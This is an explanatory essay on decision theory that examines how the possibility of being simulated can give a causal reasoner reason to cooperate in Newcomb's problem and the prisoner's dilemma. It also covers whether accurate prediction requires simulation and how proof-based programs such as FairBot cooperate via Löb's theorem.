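# Limits of the simulation route: cooperation with partners who never simulate you

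## How the chance of being simulated gives a causal reasoner a reason to cooperate

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that affects the outcome. One of its longest disputes is about choices that are correlated but do not influence each other. Two people who think alike will probably choose alike in the same situation, even if they are in separate rooms and never communicate. Some theorists hold that each of them should treat this similarity as a reason for acting. Others hold that only an act's effects can count for or against it, and that two like-minded people who both choose selfishly have each chosen correctly, even though both lose out by doing so.

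The simulation route is an argument aimed at causal decision theorists, who judge a choice only by its effects. It applies when one party simulates the other before deciding what to do. The simulated party can't be sure that it isn't the simulation, and if it is, its choice causes what the other party does. So it may have a purely causal reason to cooperate with someone it seemingly cannot influence. The statistician Radford Neal and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson first stated the argument, each as an answer to Newcomb's problem.

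### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb thought of the puzzle in 1960 but never published it. Benford (2010), who wrote several papers with Newcomb, recalls that Newcomb talked it over at length with philosophers and physicists. One of them was Robert Nozick, who published the first discussion of it in 1969.

A Predictor examines a person and then sets out two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the Predictor expects the person to take only that box, and nothing if the Predictor expects the person to take both. Nobody can change the contents once the boxes are filled. The person knows all this, knows that the Predictor is usually right, and must either take only the opaque box ("one-box") or take both ("two-box"). Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious but that people split about evenly over what it is. According to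 Benford, Newcomb himself would have taken only the opaque box.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected outcome, given that one performs it. Let the reliability R be the probability that the prediction matches the choice. A one-boxer can expect R × $1,000,000, and a two-boxer can expect $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. At R = 0.9, these are $900,000 and $101,000. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calculates that one-boxing has the higher expectation whenever R exceeds 0.5005, which is just above chance.

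Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The million is either in the opaque box or not, and taking the transparent box as well does not remove it. Two-boxing therefore yields $1,000 more whatever the Predictor did, so a causal reasoner two-boxes at every value of R.

### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Neal illustrates it with two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, who have each authorised a payment of $1,000,000 to the other. On the morning of the payment, they learn that each can cancel her authorisation and pay herself $1,000 instead. Alice faces the same sums as in Newcomb's problem,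 with a sure $1,000 for acting selfishly and a million that depends on someone she cannot reach. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the resemblance is exact, and that each player in a prisoner's dilemma with a similar partner faces a Newcomb problem in which the partner plays the Predictor's role.

The payoffs below are smaller, to make the arithmetic easier to follow. They come from *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), which uses them in a more complicated story about twins. The reasoner is the agent whose choice is in question, and the partner is the other agent, whether a Predictor or a twin. The table gives the reasoner's payoff.

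| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoner cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Reasoner defects | 5 | 2 |

Cooperating gives the reasoner c = 2 units less than defecting, whatever the partner does (3 instead of 5, or 0 instead of 2). The partner's cooperation gives the reasoner G = 3 units more than the partner's defection, whatever the reasoner does (3 instead of 0, or 5 instead of 2). In Newcomb's problem, c is $1,000 and G is $1,000,000.

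An evidential reasoner also needs to know how strongly its own choice is evidence about the partner's. Let d, the correlation shift, be the probability that the partner cooperates given that the reasoner cooperates, minus the probability that the partner cooperates given that the reasoner defects. Cooperating then changes the reasoner's expected payoff by dG − c, so an evidential reasoner cooperates when dG > c. If the partner matches either choice with the same reliability R, then d = R − (1 − R) = 2R − 1. With c = 2 and G = 3, the reasoner cooperates when 3(2R − 1) > 2, or R > 5/6. For Newcomb's problem, the same formula gives a threshold of 0.5005 for R.

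A causal reasoner ignores d when deciding whether to cooperate. As long as it believes it is in its own room and cannot influence the partner, it expects cooperating to lower its payoff by c and bring no benefit.

### The possibility of being the simulation

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, began by asking how the Predictor is right so often, a question he thought philosophers had overlooked. Some people's choices are easy to guess, but others depend on a stray memory or a long inner argument. Neal held that to predict the people who make these harder choices, a Predictor would have to measure the brain in detail and simulate it deliberating.

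Suppose the Predictor does run such a simulation. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that anything that carries out the right functions has a mind, whatever it is made of. On that view the simulation is conscious. It remembers the same childhood as the person outside and believes that it is standing in front of two boxes. The person deliberating therefore cannot know which of the two she is. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the Predictor, in the ordinary way, to put the million in the box or leave it out. One-boxing may thus cause the real person to receive $1,000,000, and at worst it costs the real person $1,000.

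Nozick defended two-boxing by arguing that a friend who could see into both boxes would certainly advise taking both. Neal replies that the friend may not be there, because the Predictor may be simulating the chooser but not the friend. He adds that a friend who understood the set-up would advise taking only the opaque box.

Aaronson reached the same conclusion separately and put it more playfully in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, a blog post of November 2005. He imagines a chooser who decides by counting the letters in some names and objects remembered from summer camp. He argues that a Predictor who can foresee that could foresee anything else about the chooser, and so must contain a copy of the chooser. That claim about prediction needs separate examination. The chooser can't tell whether they are the original by pinching themselves, because the copy does the same. Aaronson (2013)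 restated the argument more soberly in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, saying that the person and the simulation share common interests, and that anyone who might be the simulation can affect what the Predictor does "in an ordinary, causal way".

Neither man claimed to be the only discoverer. Neal reports that he wrote a paper on the idea about twenty years before 2006 and that the journal *Mind* rejected it, and Aaronson dates his own version to about 2002. Looking back, Neal is surprised by how close others had come. Lewis wrote in 1979 that simulation is the predictive process par excellence, and he described a Predictor who builds a replica of the chooser and watches what it does. But Lewis did not ask how the chooser could know that he was not the replica.

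The argument does not require backward causation, which Nozick ruled out, though this is a common objection. The forum post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, by a mathematics student who arrived at the idea independently, sets out the order of events. The Predictor scans the person, runs the simulation, sees what the simulation chooses, fills the real boxes accordingly, and only then invites the real person to choose. The simulation's choice therefore determines what goes into the boxes, and the real person's later choice has no effect on their contents. Replying to a sceptic under the post, Neal described this as two people making two decisions, the only oddity being that neither knows which one he is. He added that such uncertainty is common. For example, someone may know from family lore that he descends from a famous person but not whether he is the grandchild or the great-grandchild.

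### What the chance is worth

How strong a reason this gives depends on the reasoner's probability that it is the simulation. Call this probability p, the self-locating credence: "self-locating" because it concerns who and where the reasoner is, not what the world contains. If the Predictor runs exactly one simulation, and nothing the reasoner can observe tells the two apart, the natural value is 1/2. One-boxing then gains $1,000,000 in the half of cases where the reasoner is the simulation and loses $1,000 in the other half:

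0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

Both Neal and Cooper and colleagues arrive at this figure. On CDT's own terms, then, the reasoner should one-box, and by a wide margin.

The prisoner's dilemma works the same way if the partner simulates the reasoner once and makes the same choice as the simulation. Four situations are possible. The entries are payoffs to the real reasoner, assuming the simulation cares about those payoffs too.

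| | Reasoner is real; simulation cooperated | Reasoner is real; simulation defected | Reasoner is the simulation; real one cooperates | Reasoner is the simulation; real one defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Defect | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Difference | −2 | −2 | +3 | +3 |

The last row has only two values. A real reasoner loses 2 by cooperating, whatever the simulation did. If the reasoner is simulated, its cooperation gains 3 for the real one, whatever the real one does later. The causal reasoner can therefore ignore how closely the two resemble each other and weight the two values by p. With p = 1/2, cooperating is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = +0.5.

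That figure is less than the full unit by which mutual cooperation beats mutual defection because two instances of the reasoner face the choice, and each contributes half of the total. An instance is any running of the reasoner's own decision process, whether in its own body or inside a partner's computation. Neal gives the same explanation for Newcomb's problem, where one-boxing brings $999,000 in all but each decision accounts for only $499,500.

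In general, a causal reasoner gains G with probability p and loses c with probability 1 − p, so it cooperates when

pG > (1 − p)c, which is the same as p > c/(G + c).

| | Cost c | Gain G | Causal reasoner cooperates if | Evidential reasoner cooperates if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma above | 2 | 3 | p > 2/5 | d > 2/3, or R > 5/6 |
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | p > 1/1001 | d > 1/1000, or R > 0.5005 |

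In Newcomb's problem, a causal reasoner should one-box if it thinks the chance that it is the simulation is even slightly above one in a thousand, so a modest suspicion that the Predictor uses simulation is enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, the stakes on both sides are of similar size, so the reasoner should cooperate only if its credence that it is the simulation is above 40%. That is close to the 50% it would have if it were certain that its partner simulates it.

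Partners who simulate only some of the time may not give a causal reasoner enough reason to cooperate. Cooper and colleagues describe a Predictor who tosses a coin, fills the opaque box at random on heads, and simulates the chooser on tails. This Predictor is right 75% of the time. "Halfers" and "thirders" disagree about p, the credence the chooser should have in being the simulation. Halfers keep the probability of tails at 1/2, because the chooser was going to face the boxes however the coin fell. They split that half equally between the simulated and real choosers, so p = 1/4. Thirders count instances of the chooser. Tails produces two and heads produces one, so tails gets 2/3 and p = 1/3. Either value is more than enough to justify one-boxing, but both are below the 2/5 that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma requires.

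If the partner in the prisoner's dilemma simulates three times in four and otherwise chooses at random, a thirder's credence rises to 3/7, just over the threshold, and a thirder cooperates. A halfer's credence is 3/8, just under the threshold, and a halfer defects. For this partner d is 3/4, which is above 2/3, so an evidential reasoner cooperates too. The thirder and the evidential reasoner agree because, when the partner simulates with probability s, the thirder's p is s/(1 + s), and substituting that into the causal rule gives sG > c, which is the evidential rule with s in place of d. The halfer's p is s/2, which gives a stricter test, s > 4/5. So even among causal reasoners who accept the simulation route, how much cooperation it supports depends on an unsettled question about probability.

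The two rules match only while simulation produces all of the correlation. Suppose a partner agrees with the reasoner 99.9% of the time for some other reason, and the reasoner knows this. For an evidential reasoner, cooperating is worth 0.998 × 3 − 2, or nearly a full unit. For a causal reasoner, p is 0, so the term pG vanishes and cooperating is worth −c, which here is −2. Raising the reliability to 99.9999% slightly increases the evidential value and leaves the causal value unchanged. Neal accepts this consequence. If Alice's choosing to cooperate raises her own estimate of the chance that Sue cooperates by even a tenth of a percentage point, EDT favours cooperating, but CDT favours taking the $1,000 because Alice does not control Sue.

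### Four conditions

The argument goes through only if all of the following hold.

1. An instance of the reasoner exists inside the process by which the partner decides.
2. The output of that instance causes the partner's act.
3. The reasoner cannot rule out being that instance.
4. The reasoner cares about the real reasoner's payoff even if it is the simulation.

Whether a simulated instance of the reasoner exists depends on how the partner makes its predictions, which the reasoner may not know. The argument requires only that this partner simulates the reasoner, or that the reasoner thinks this likely enough. It does not require Aaronson's assumption that every good predictor works by simulation.

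A reasoner who is probably a simulation may still have little causal influence on the partner's choice. Neal considers a Predictor who runs three simulations and follows the majority. The reasoner is then a simulation with probability 3/4, far above either threshold, but a single simulation makes a difference only if the other two disagree. If all of them are certain to cooperate, the others never disagree, so an instance that defects loses nothing if it is simulated and gains 2 if it is real. Neal's solution is to randomise. In Newcomb's problem the best policy is to one-box with a probability of about 0.9998, which adds eight cents to the expected million. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the same method gives a probability of cooperating of about 0.87, for an expected payoff of 3.12 against 3 for certain cooperation. The rule p > c/(G + c) therefore applies to a partner who runs one simulation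 and copies its choice.

A chooser can be unsure whether she is the simulation only if the simulation is detailed enough and has experiences. It must include the room, the boxes and the pencil on the desk, or the simulated chooser could notice that something was missing. Someone who believes that a computation could imitate her reasoning without having any inner life can reply that she plainly has one, and so is not the computation. Neal grants this, and says he would then treat the simulation like any other statistical method of prediction, which would lead a causal reasoner to take both boxes again.

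The argument also requires the simulation to care about what happens to the real person, and this requirement is the easiest to overlook and perhaps the most open to challenge. The simulation will probably cease to exist once it has chosen, and it will never spend the money. If it cares only about what happens to itself, nothing it does as a simulation matters to it, so it should decide as though it were real. Neal points out that CDT then goes back to two-boxing. He thinks this indifference would be bizarre, because the simulation's thoughts are nearly identical to the real person's and it is never sure that it is not the real person. He doubts that the indifference is even coherent, because a person changes from minute to minute, and someone who doesn't care about a near-duplicate would seem to have no reason to care about his own future self. In 2006 he also offered a simpler way out,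 in which the chooser had always meant to give the money to charity. Aaronson, in reply to a commenter on his post, made the concern part of the problem by assuming that the goal is to maximise the earnings of the "you" in the real world.

*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* is more candid about the assumption that a simulation would care about the original's payoff. It expresses uncertainty about whether the assumption is reasonable, calls it a possible point of failure, and adds only that a designer would want to build such behaviour into an agent. That level of confidence seems right. Neal's comparison with one's future self will persuade people who already think that personal identity is a matter of resemblance. Someone who wants good things to happen to the very subject having these thoughts can accept everything else in the argument and still defect. The difficulty is clearer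 in the prisoner's dilemma than in Newcomb's problem, because the standard version of the dilemma stipulates that the players are selfish without saying whether a selfish player cares about the original it may be a copy of. Partial concern may not be enough either. If the simulation gives the real reasoner's payoff a weight w between 0 and 1, the rule becomes pwG > (1 − p)c, and at p = 1/2 the prisoner's dilemma above requires w to exceed 2/3. Newcomb's problem requires a weight of just over one in a thousand.

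The question of care doesn't arise with partners who never simulate the reasoner. A partner who predicts by proof derives a theorem about what the reasoner will do without running its decision process, so the reasoner can't be a simulated instance whose output causes the partner's act, because none exists. A partner who resembles the reasoner through common origins or convergent evolution decides by its own process, so the reasoner knows which party it is and its output doesn't affect the partner's act. Distant civilizations that never model one another contain no instances of one another, and no influence passes between them, so neither can cause what the other does. In all three cases p is 0 for a reasoner who knows the situation, and its causal reason to cooperate disappears unless self-locating beliefs can somehow be extended to partners who run no simulation.

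## Whether accurate prediction requires simulation

If every good predictor had to simulate the people it predicts, anyone facing a reliable Predictor could suspect that she was the simulation, and the simulation route would leave few cases uncovered. Lewis, Aaronson and Neal have each linked prediction to simulation, but their claims differ in strength.

### The case for the claim

Lewis's claim is the weakest. Calling simulation the predictive process par excellence, as he did, ranks it first but leaves room for others.

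Aaronson makes the boldest version of this claim in *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, the notes of a university lecture on free will. He defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. He calls the Predictor's task "you-complete" because a chooser, like his letter-counter, could base her decision on any fact about herself. The term comes from the theory of computation, where a problem is complete for a class if a method for solving it would solve every other problem in the class.

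In his 2013 essay, Aaronson argues that no test could distinguish a perfect predictor of a person from a second instance of that person, because both would respond identically to every situation. If so, nobody is entitled to call one of them real and the other a mere model. When a student pointed out that a machine able to simulate one person could presumably simulate others, he changed "you-complete" to "you-hard", meaning that the Predictor's computation must create a copy of the chooser but may also do much else.

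Both steps assume more than Newcomb's problem requires. The first concerns what a chooser could do, such as letting the letters in a name decide. Most people probably won't do that, and a Predictor can do well without being ready for those who do. Similarly, in the theory of computation, a complete problem may be very hard in its worst cases and easy in most of the cases that come up. The second step concerns a predictor that matches a person in every situation, whereas Newcomb's Predictor answers one question with two possible answers and would be right half the time by tossing a coin.

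When a student at Aaronson's lecture suggested that a limited set of data would predict people very well most of the time, he replied that this was probably true. He had once written a simple program that guessed whether a person would next type "f" or "d", and it was right 70% to 80% of the time because people who try to type at random alternate too often. He couldn't beat it himself, although he knew exactly how it worked. Against one student, however, it was right only 50% of the time. Aaronson also said that a Predictor who is right 90% of the time still poses Newcomb's paradox, but his reason for thinking that the Predictor contains a copy of the person it predicts applies only to far more accurate predictors.

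Neal makes a narrower claim, about near-perfect prediction only. His 2026 argument has five steps.

1. A statistical predictor learns from earlier people who resemble the participant.
2. The more it takes into account about her, down to the strengths of individual synapses, the less any earlier person resembles her.
3. Beyond some level of detail, only an understanding of how the brain works can turn the information into a prediction.
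4. Some people's choices turn on a stray memory or a broken pencil lead, so the Predictor must follow their thoughts and their surroundings in detail.
5. Given functionalism, a simulation that does this is conscious and can't tell that it is not the real participant.

Neal gives R = 0.9999 as an example of the accuracy he has in mind, and he says only that simulation "seems necessary" to reach it. In 2006 he had asked anyone who took the paradox seriously to give at least a hint of how a Predictor could be so accurate without simulation or backward causation.

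The third and fourth steps are open to question. Someone who understands how a system works can sometimes predict what it will do without running it. Astronomers can calculate the date of an eclipse without stepping through every day before it, whereas weather forecasters have to advance their models hour by hour. A brain is probably more like the weather, but nobody has shown that a single yes-or-no choice is as hard to predict as the whole train of thought that leads to it.

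The fourth step also depends on how many people choose in the erratic way that Neal describes. Suppose a Predictor without simulation is always right about settled choosers and only guesses about the rest. It reaches R = 0.95 if one chooser in ten is unsettled, but it reaches 0.9999 only if at most one in 5,000 is. Neal's figure is therefore plausible for people in general, since he requires the participants to include careful thinkers and people who make each choice. But it relies on an estimate of how much people vary, which nobody has measured.

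### A predictor that sorts people into categories

For lower accuracies, Neal describes a Predictor that needs neither simulation nor future technology. It relies on the observation that groups of people differ on average in almost everything, and so presumably in how often they one-box. The Predictor picks some observable attributes, which in one of Neal's examples are birth in North America, never having taken a philosophy course, a height under 180 cm and a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. These four attributes and their opposites combine into sixteen categories. An attribute can help the Predictor without influencing the choice. Height, for example, probably has little effect on how people reason about boxes, but shorter people are more likely to be women, and women may choose differently from men.

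The Predictor then needs to know each category's share of the population and the proportion of its members who one-box. It can find the share by counting. To find the proportion who one-box, it has to deceive people, because they often answer a hypothetical question differently from how they would act. The Predictor recruits people from each category, uses faked evidence to persuade them that they face a real Newcomb problem with a Predictor of some stated reliability, and watches what they do. If the results would support that reliability, the real game can begin, and what the Predictor tells participants is now true. Otherwise, it lowers the stated reliability and tries again with new people.

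Suppose 800 people belong to the first of two categories and 200 to the second, and that 40 of the 800 and 110 of the 200 one-box. The obvious method is to predict two-boxing for everyone in the first category and one-boxing for everyone in the second. It is right about 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73%) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89%). To be equally reliable for both, the Predictor can predict one-boxing for a random 13.9% of the first category. It then correctly predicts about six more one-boxers and misjudges about 106 more two-boxers, which brings both rates to 77%. Neal shows that this is the highest equal accuracy these proportions allow.

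More attributes allow finer categories, but twenty attributes produce over a million categories, too many to sample one by one. Neal suggests a statistical model that assumes the attributes interact only in pairs. By his formula, this model needs 231 numbers for twenty attributes, while a full description would need about two million.

The proportions in these examples are invented. The closest thing to a measurement is an experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky (1992), which Neal discusses. Forty people answered several dozen questions about prisoner's dilemmas and then faced a Newcomb problem for small stakes. The experimenters told them that a program from MIT had analysed their earlier answers and had so far been remarkably successful. No such program existed. Of the forty participants, 65% took only one box. Shafir and Tversky found that a simple rule applied to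 the earlier answers would have identified 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal warns that this is probably too high, because they chose and tested the rule on the same forty people. There were only fourteen two-boxers, so classifying one of them differently would change the second figure by seven points.

A category predictor never represents the participant's reasoning, and it would make the same prediction with the same probability if someone else from her category took her place. It therefore runs no computation that she could be, so the first of the four conditions for the simulation route fails. She might still suspect that she is one of the people on whom the Predictor is practising, whose choices do affect later predictions. That would not help a causal reasoner who wants money for herself, because a practice subject's choice slightly shifts the average for her category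 and could affect only strangers' boxes.

### How much accuracy cooperation needs

Modest predictors like these matter because an evidential reasoner doesn't need a near-perfect predictor. The table applies the previous section's rule, that cooperating is worth dG − c, to the category predictors and to Shafir and Tversky's rule.

| Predictor | Reliability | Value of one-boxing in Newcomb's problem (EDT) | Value of cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma (EDT) |
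|---|---|---|---|
| Three categories, invented proportions | 0.707 | +$413,000 | −0.76 |
| Shafir and Tversky's rule | 0.70 and 0.71 | +$409,000 | −0.77 |
| Two categories, as above | 0.770 | +$539,000 | −0.38 |
| Two categories, all one-boxers in the smaller | 0.941 | +$881,000 | +0.65 |

For a causal reasoner who knows how the prediction works, the corresponding values are −$1,000 and −2 in every row. So the two theories disagree in Newcomb's problem about predictors that someone could build now. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 2 and 0, they disagree only if R exceeds 5/6, and only the last of these predictors is that accurate. Its accuracy comes from the favourable assumption that one-boxers are rare and all belong to a category containing a tenth of the population.

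Nozick thought it crucial that the Predictor be almost certain to be right, and presumed that at a reliability of 0.6 everyone would take both boxes. Neal disagrees, and points out that philosophers commonly set the Predictor's reliability at 90%. An argument that links only near-perfect prediction to simulation therefore does not apply to most of these discussions.

Category predictors also pose a difficulty for the evidential reasoner, because R is the Predictor's success rate with people in general and she needs its success rate with her. Neal illustrates this with a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019), in which an oracle asks a student only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She is, and she knows that nearly all her colleagues two-box, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. Her choice then tells her nothing more about its contents, so d is zero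 for her and EDT also favours taking both boxes. The problem remains a real one only if participants don't know their own category or can't tell how its members tend to choose.

Neal calculates how much a participant's knowledge about herself can weaken the correlation. Suppose there are two categories, R is 0.7, and she starts with no idea how often either category one-boxes. If she knows she belongs to the category that makes up 20% of the population, she should put the Predictor's chance of being right about her at 0.63. In another of his examples, the two categories are of equal size, but she has a private trait that the Predictor ignores and that only 20% of people share, and the chance is 0.56. Both figures are high enough for an evidential reasoner to one-box, but well below the 5/6 needed in the prisoner's dilemma.

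A participant who doesn't know the Predictor's method has to infer it from the record, which may be weak evidence. In Aaronson's 2013 version, the Predictor has been right in hundreds of games without a miss. Three hundred straight successes show, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below the 0.01% in Neal's example would take about 30,000 games without a miss. This hardly matters to a causal reasoner in Newcomb's problem, because a 1% chance that the Predictor simulates her is enough to make one-boxing worthwhile. To cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, however, she must be at least two-thirds sure that her partner simulates her, or 80% sure if she is a halfer. A good record alone can't justify that much confidence unless accurate prediction requires simulation.

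### Simulations that err and simulations without experience

A predictor can also simulate and still be unreliable. In his 2006 paper, Neal imagines a Predictor who runs a highly accurate simulation and then leaves the boxes to a careless assistant. If the assistant fills the opaque box wrongly one time in five, R = 0.8. If the chooser is the simulation, one-boxing raises the chance of the million from 0.2 to 0.8, which is worth $600,000. If she is real, it costs $1,000. With equal credence in each, a causal reasoner values one-boxing at $299,500. Against an equally reliable category predictor, she values it at −$1,000. CDT therefore recommends one-boxing against the first Predictor and two-boxing against the second.

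Simulating a human being may not produce near-perfect accuracy. Neal notes that quantum physics rules out a perfect simulation, because the no-cloning theorem implies that nobody can copy an unknown quantum state without disturbing it. In 2005, a commenter on Aaronson's blog raised a related objection, arguing that an exact copy of a person would choose differently because nature is fundamentally random. Aaronson replied that a Predictor who knew the quantum state of the brain would need only the probabilities of the person's choices. This answers the objection about randomness, but the Predictor would still have to learn the state. Neal guesses that a Predictor with technology he calls fantastic could in principle measure a brain well enough to create a similar conscious being, but that for some participants this being would often choose differently from the original. If he is right, R =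 0.9999 may be impossible to achieve for human choosers by any method.

The last step of Neal's argument, that the simulation would have a mind that can't tell whether it is simulated, depends on functionalism. If the simulation were instead a philosophical "zombie", with no experiences, Neal would treat it like prediction by category, and a causal reasoner would take both boxes. But the zombie would reason the same way, conclude from its supposed experiences that it was real, and also take both boxes. The Predictor would therefore leave the opaque box empty, and the participant, though right about being real, would get only $1,000.

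A speculative idea from quantum physics may supply the hint that Neal asked for in 2006. FQXi's *Outside the Box*, an article from an institute that supports research on the foundations of physics, applies counterfactual quantum computation to Newcomb's problem. This method infers a computation's result without performing the computation. It derives from the Elitzur–Vaidman bomb tester, a thought experiment in which someone finds out whether a bomb works without setting it off. A Predictor using the method might learn what the simulation would choose without creating a conscious copy. The proposal relies on hardware as fantastic as Neal's, and whether it avoids a copy may depend on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. But it at least shows that accurate prediction and simulation are separate ideas, even in Neal's extreme case.

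### Programs that a partner can read

A partner can accurately predict some simple decision procedures without simulating them. Suppose a program adds up the first trillion prime numbers, stores the total, never uses it, and then outputs "cooperate". Running it would take a long time, but a partner who reads the code can see that the addition must end and that nothing after it depends on the total, and so can predict cooperation immediately and with certainty. Compilers routinely delete useless steps of this kind. Because the partner never runs the sum, an agent that found itself partway through it, and knew how the partner worked, could conclude that it was the original rather than a simulation.

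A partner who reads a program's code can sometimes use mathematics to predict its output without running it. Suppose a program adds the whole numbers from 1 to a billion, one at a time, and cooperates if the total is even. The partner can't ignore the total, but the sum of the numbers from 1 to n is n(n + 1)/2, so the partner can calculate it with a few arithmetic operations instead of a billion additions. The total is 500,000,000,500,000,000, which is even, so the program will cooperate.

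Other programs have no known shortcut for predicting what they will do. A cryptographic hash function is a scrambling procedure designed so that no one can foresee its output without calculating it. Suppose that a program starts from a fixed number, applies such a function a trillion times, each time to the previous result, and cooperates if the final number is even. As far as anyone knows, a partner must carry out all trillion steps to predict the program's choice better than a coin toss would. That means running the program's own decision process, so the first condition for the simulation route holds. However, nobody has proved that a shortcut is impossible.

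No method of prediction works on every program. A program that could consult its partner's prediction and then do the opposite would defeat any partner, whether the partner simulates the program or reads it. When a student at Aaronson's lecture proposed doing whatever the simulation doesn't do, Aaronson agreed that the chooser would win if she had a copy of the Predictor's computer, but she doesn't have one in the problem.

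Neal considers AI participants running on ordinary digital computers. A Predictor could predict such a participant perfectly by copying its exact state and running the copy on a faster machine in the same artificial surroundings. He leaves open whether two identical runs would amount to two conscious beings or one, which could affect how confident the participant is that it is the copy. But a partner who can copy a program can also inspect it, and can often predict it that way without running it. So even if a program has always been predicted correctly, that is poor evidence that anyone has simulated it.

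People can't be read in this way. Crude methods that don't simulate anyone have predicted people's choices with about 70% to 80% accuracy in small or informal tests, and nobody knows how much closer shortcuts can get to 99.99%. A person with a long-settled view about Newcomb's problem may be almost as predictable as the program that ends in "cooperate", while someone whose choice depends on a stray memory may be closer to the program that applies the hash function. For programs, the question is how a partner can be sure that its shortcut is valid, and the strictest answer is that it must have a proof.

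## Partners who predict by proof

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two people each write a computer program to play for them. Each program receives the other's source code and then cooperates or defects, and the two people collect the payoffs. A program can base its choice on what the other program will do, and it may be able to work that out mathematically, without running the other program.

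The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied such games in 2004 and introduced the idea of a program equilibrium, a pair of programs where neither author could do better by replacing only their own. One example is a pair of CliqueBots, programs that cooperate if the other program's text is identical to their own and defect otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and an author who replaces one does worse because the other then defects. But this cooperation is fragile, because adding a harmless comment to one program's code makes both defect.

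### FairBot and Löb's theorem

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues looked for programs that respond to what the other program does, regardless of how it is written. Their basic example is FairBot, which cooperates if there is a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Numbers can encode any program or proof, so PA can express claims about what a program does.

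It is not obvious what two FairBots will do, because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, which looks like an endless regress. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report asking a total of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two FairBots with a limited proof search would do. Around 95% guessed that the search would fail and the programs would defect.

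In fact they cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the proof to Vladimir Slepnev, and it has four steps.

1. Let P be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate".
2. Suppose that P has a proof in PA. Each FairBot looks for proofs of the other's cooperation, and a proof of P supplies one, so both cooperate. P is then true.
3. Step 2 relies only on the code of the two programs, so it can itself be turned into a proof in PA. PA therefore proves the sentence "if P is provable, then P".
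4. By Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, whenever PA proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P. So a proof of P exists, both FairBots find it, and both cooperate.

The fourth step is surprising. Anyone who trusts PA believes, of every sentence, that it is true if PA proves it. Löb's theorem implies that PA can prove this about a particular sentence only when it can prove the sentence itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. If PA could prove "if PA proves the Riemann hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true", it could prove the hypothesis.

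The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself. A method that goes back to Kurt Gödel makes L equivalent, in PA, to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is also provable. PA can verify any proof of L, so "L is provable" is provable too. Together these give a proof of P. The theorem assumes that PA proves "if P is provable, then P", so P follows.

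That argument derived P from the supposition that L is provable. It therefore proves "if L is provable, then P", which is equivalent to L. So L has a proof, PA can verify that it does, and P follows without any supposition. Because L refers directly to its own provability, the argument avoids the expected regress, in which one program proves that the other proves that the first proves something.

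The two programs do not have to be copies. Let A be "the first program cooperates" and B be "the second program cooperates". PA proves that if A is provable then B is true, and that if B is provable then A is true. PA therefore proves that if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves "A and B", so both programs cooperate. Barasz and colleagues point out that two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and in many cases even if they search for proofs in different formal systems.

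Two copies of FairBot cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs, although both would defect if they found none. The outcome depends on which act requires a proof. Critch and colleagues consider the mirror image of FairBot, a program that defects if it finds a proof that the other will defect, and otherwise cooperates. By the same theorem, two copies of this program defect against each other if they can search for long enough proofs, even though it looks friendlier than FairBot.

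If PA proves only truths, no program can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates, because FairBot cooperates only when it has found a proof that the other program cooperates. In the running example, FairBot can therefore get 5, 3 or 2 but never 0.

FairBot gets 3 against a program that cooperates with everyone, when it could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw and propose PrudentBot, which before cooperating also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but it defects against unconditional cooperators.

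### A limit on the length of proofs

Nobody could run FairBot as Barasz and colleagues define it, because no procedure can decide in every case whether a sentence has a proof. Critch's bounded FairBot instead searches every proof of up to k characters and defects if none of them shows that the other program cooperates. Critch limits characters rather than lines because even a three-line proof could contain a line too long for any computer to store.

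A proof budget of ten characters is too small to prove even that a program that always defects will defect. A budget of a billion characters, which Critch and colleagues put at around 200,000 pages, is more than enough.

The proof that both programs cooperate must fit within the budget of k characters. Critch proved a bounded version of Löb's theorem which guarantees that it fits once k is large enough. A single general proof of fixed length covers all large values of k. A proof for a particular budget adds a few lines that mention k, and their length grows only with the number of digits in k. For example, a budget of a trillion characters takes 40 binary digits to write down. The budget therefore grows much faster than the proof as k increases.

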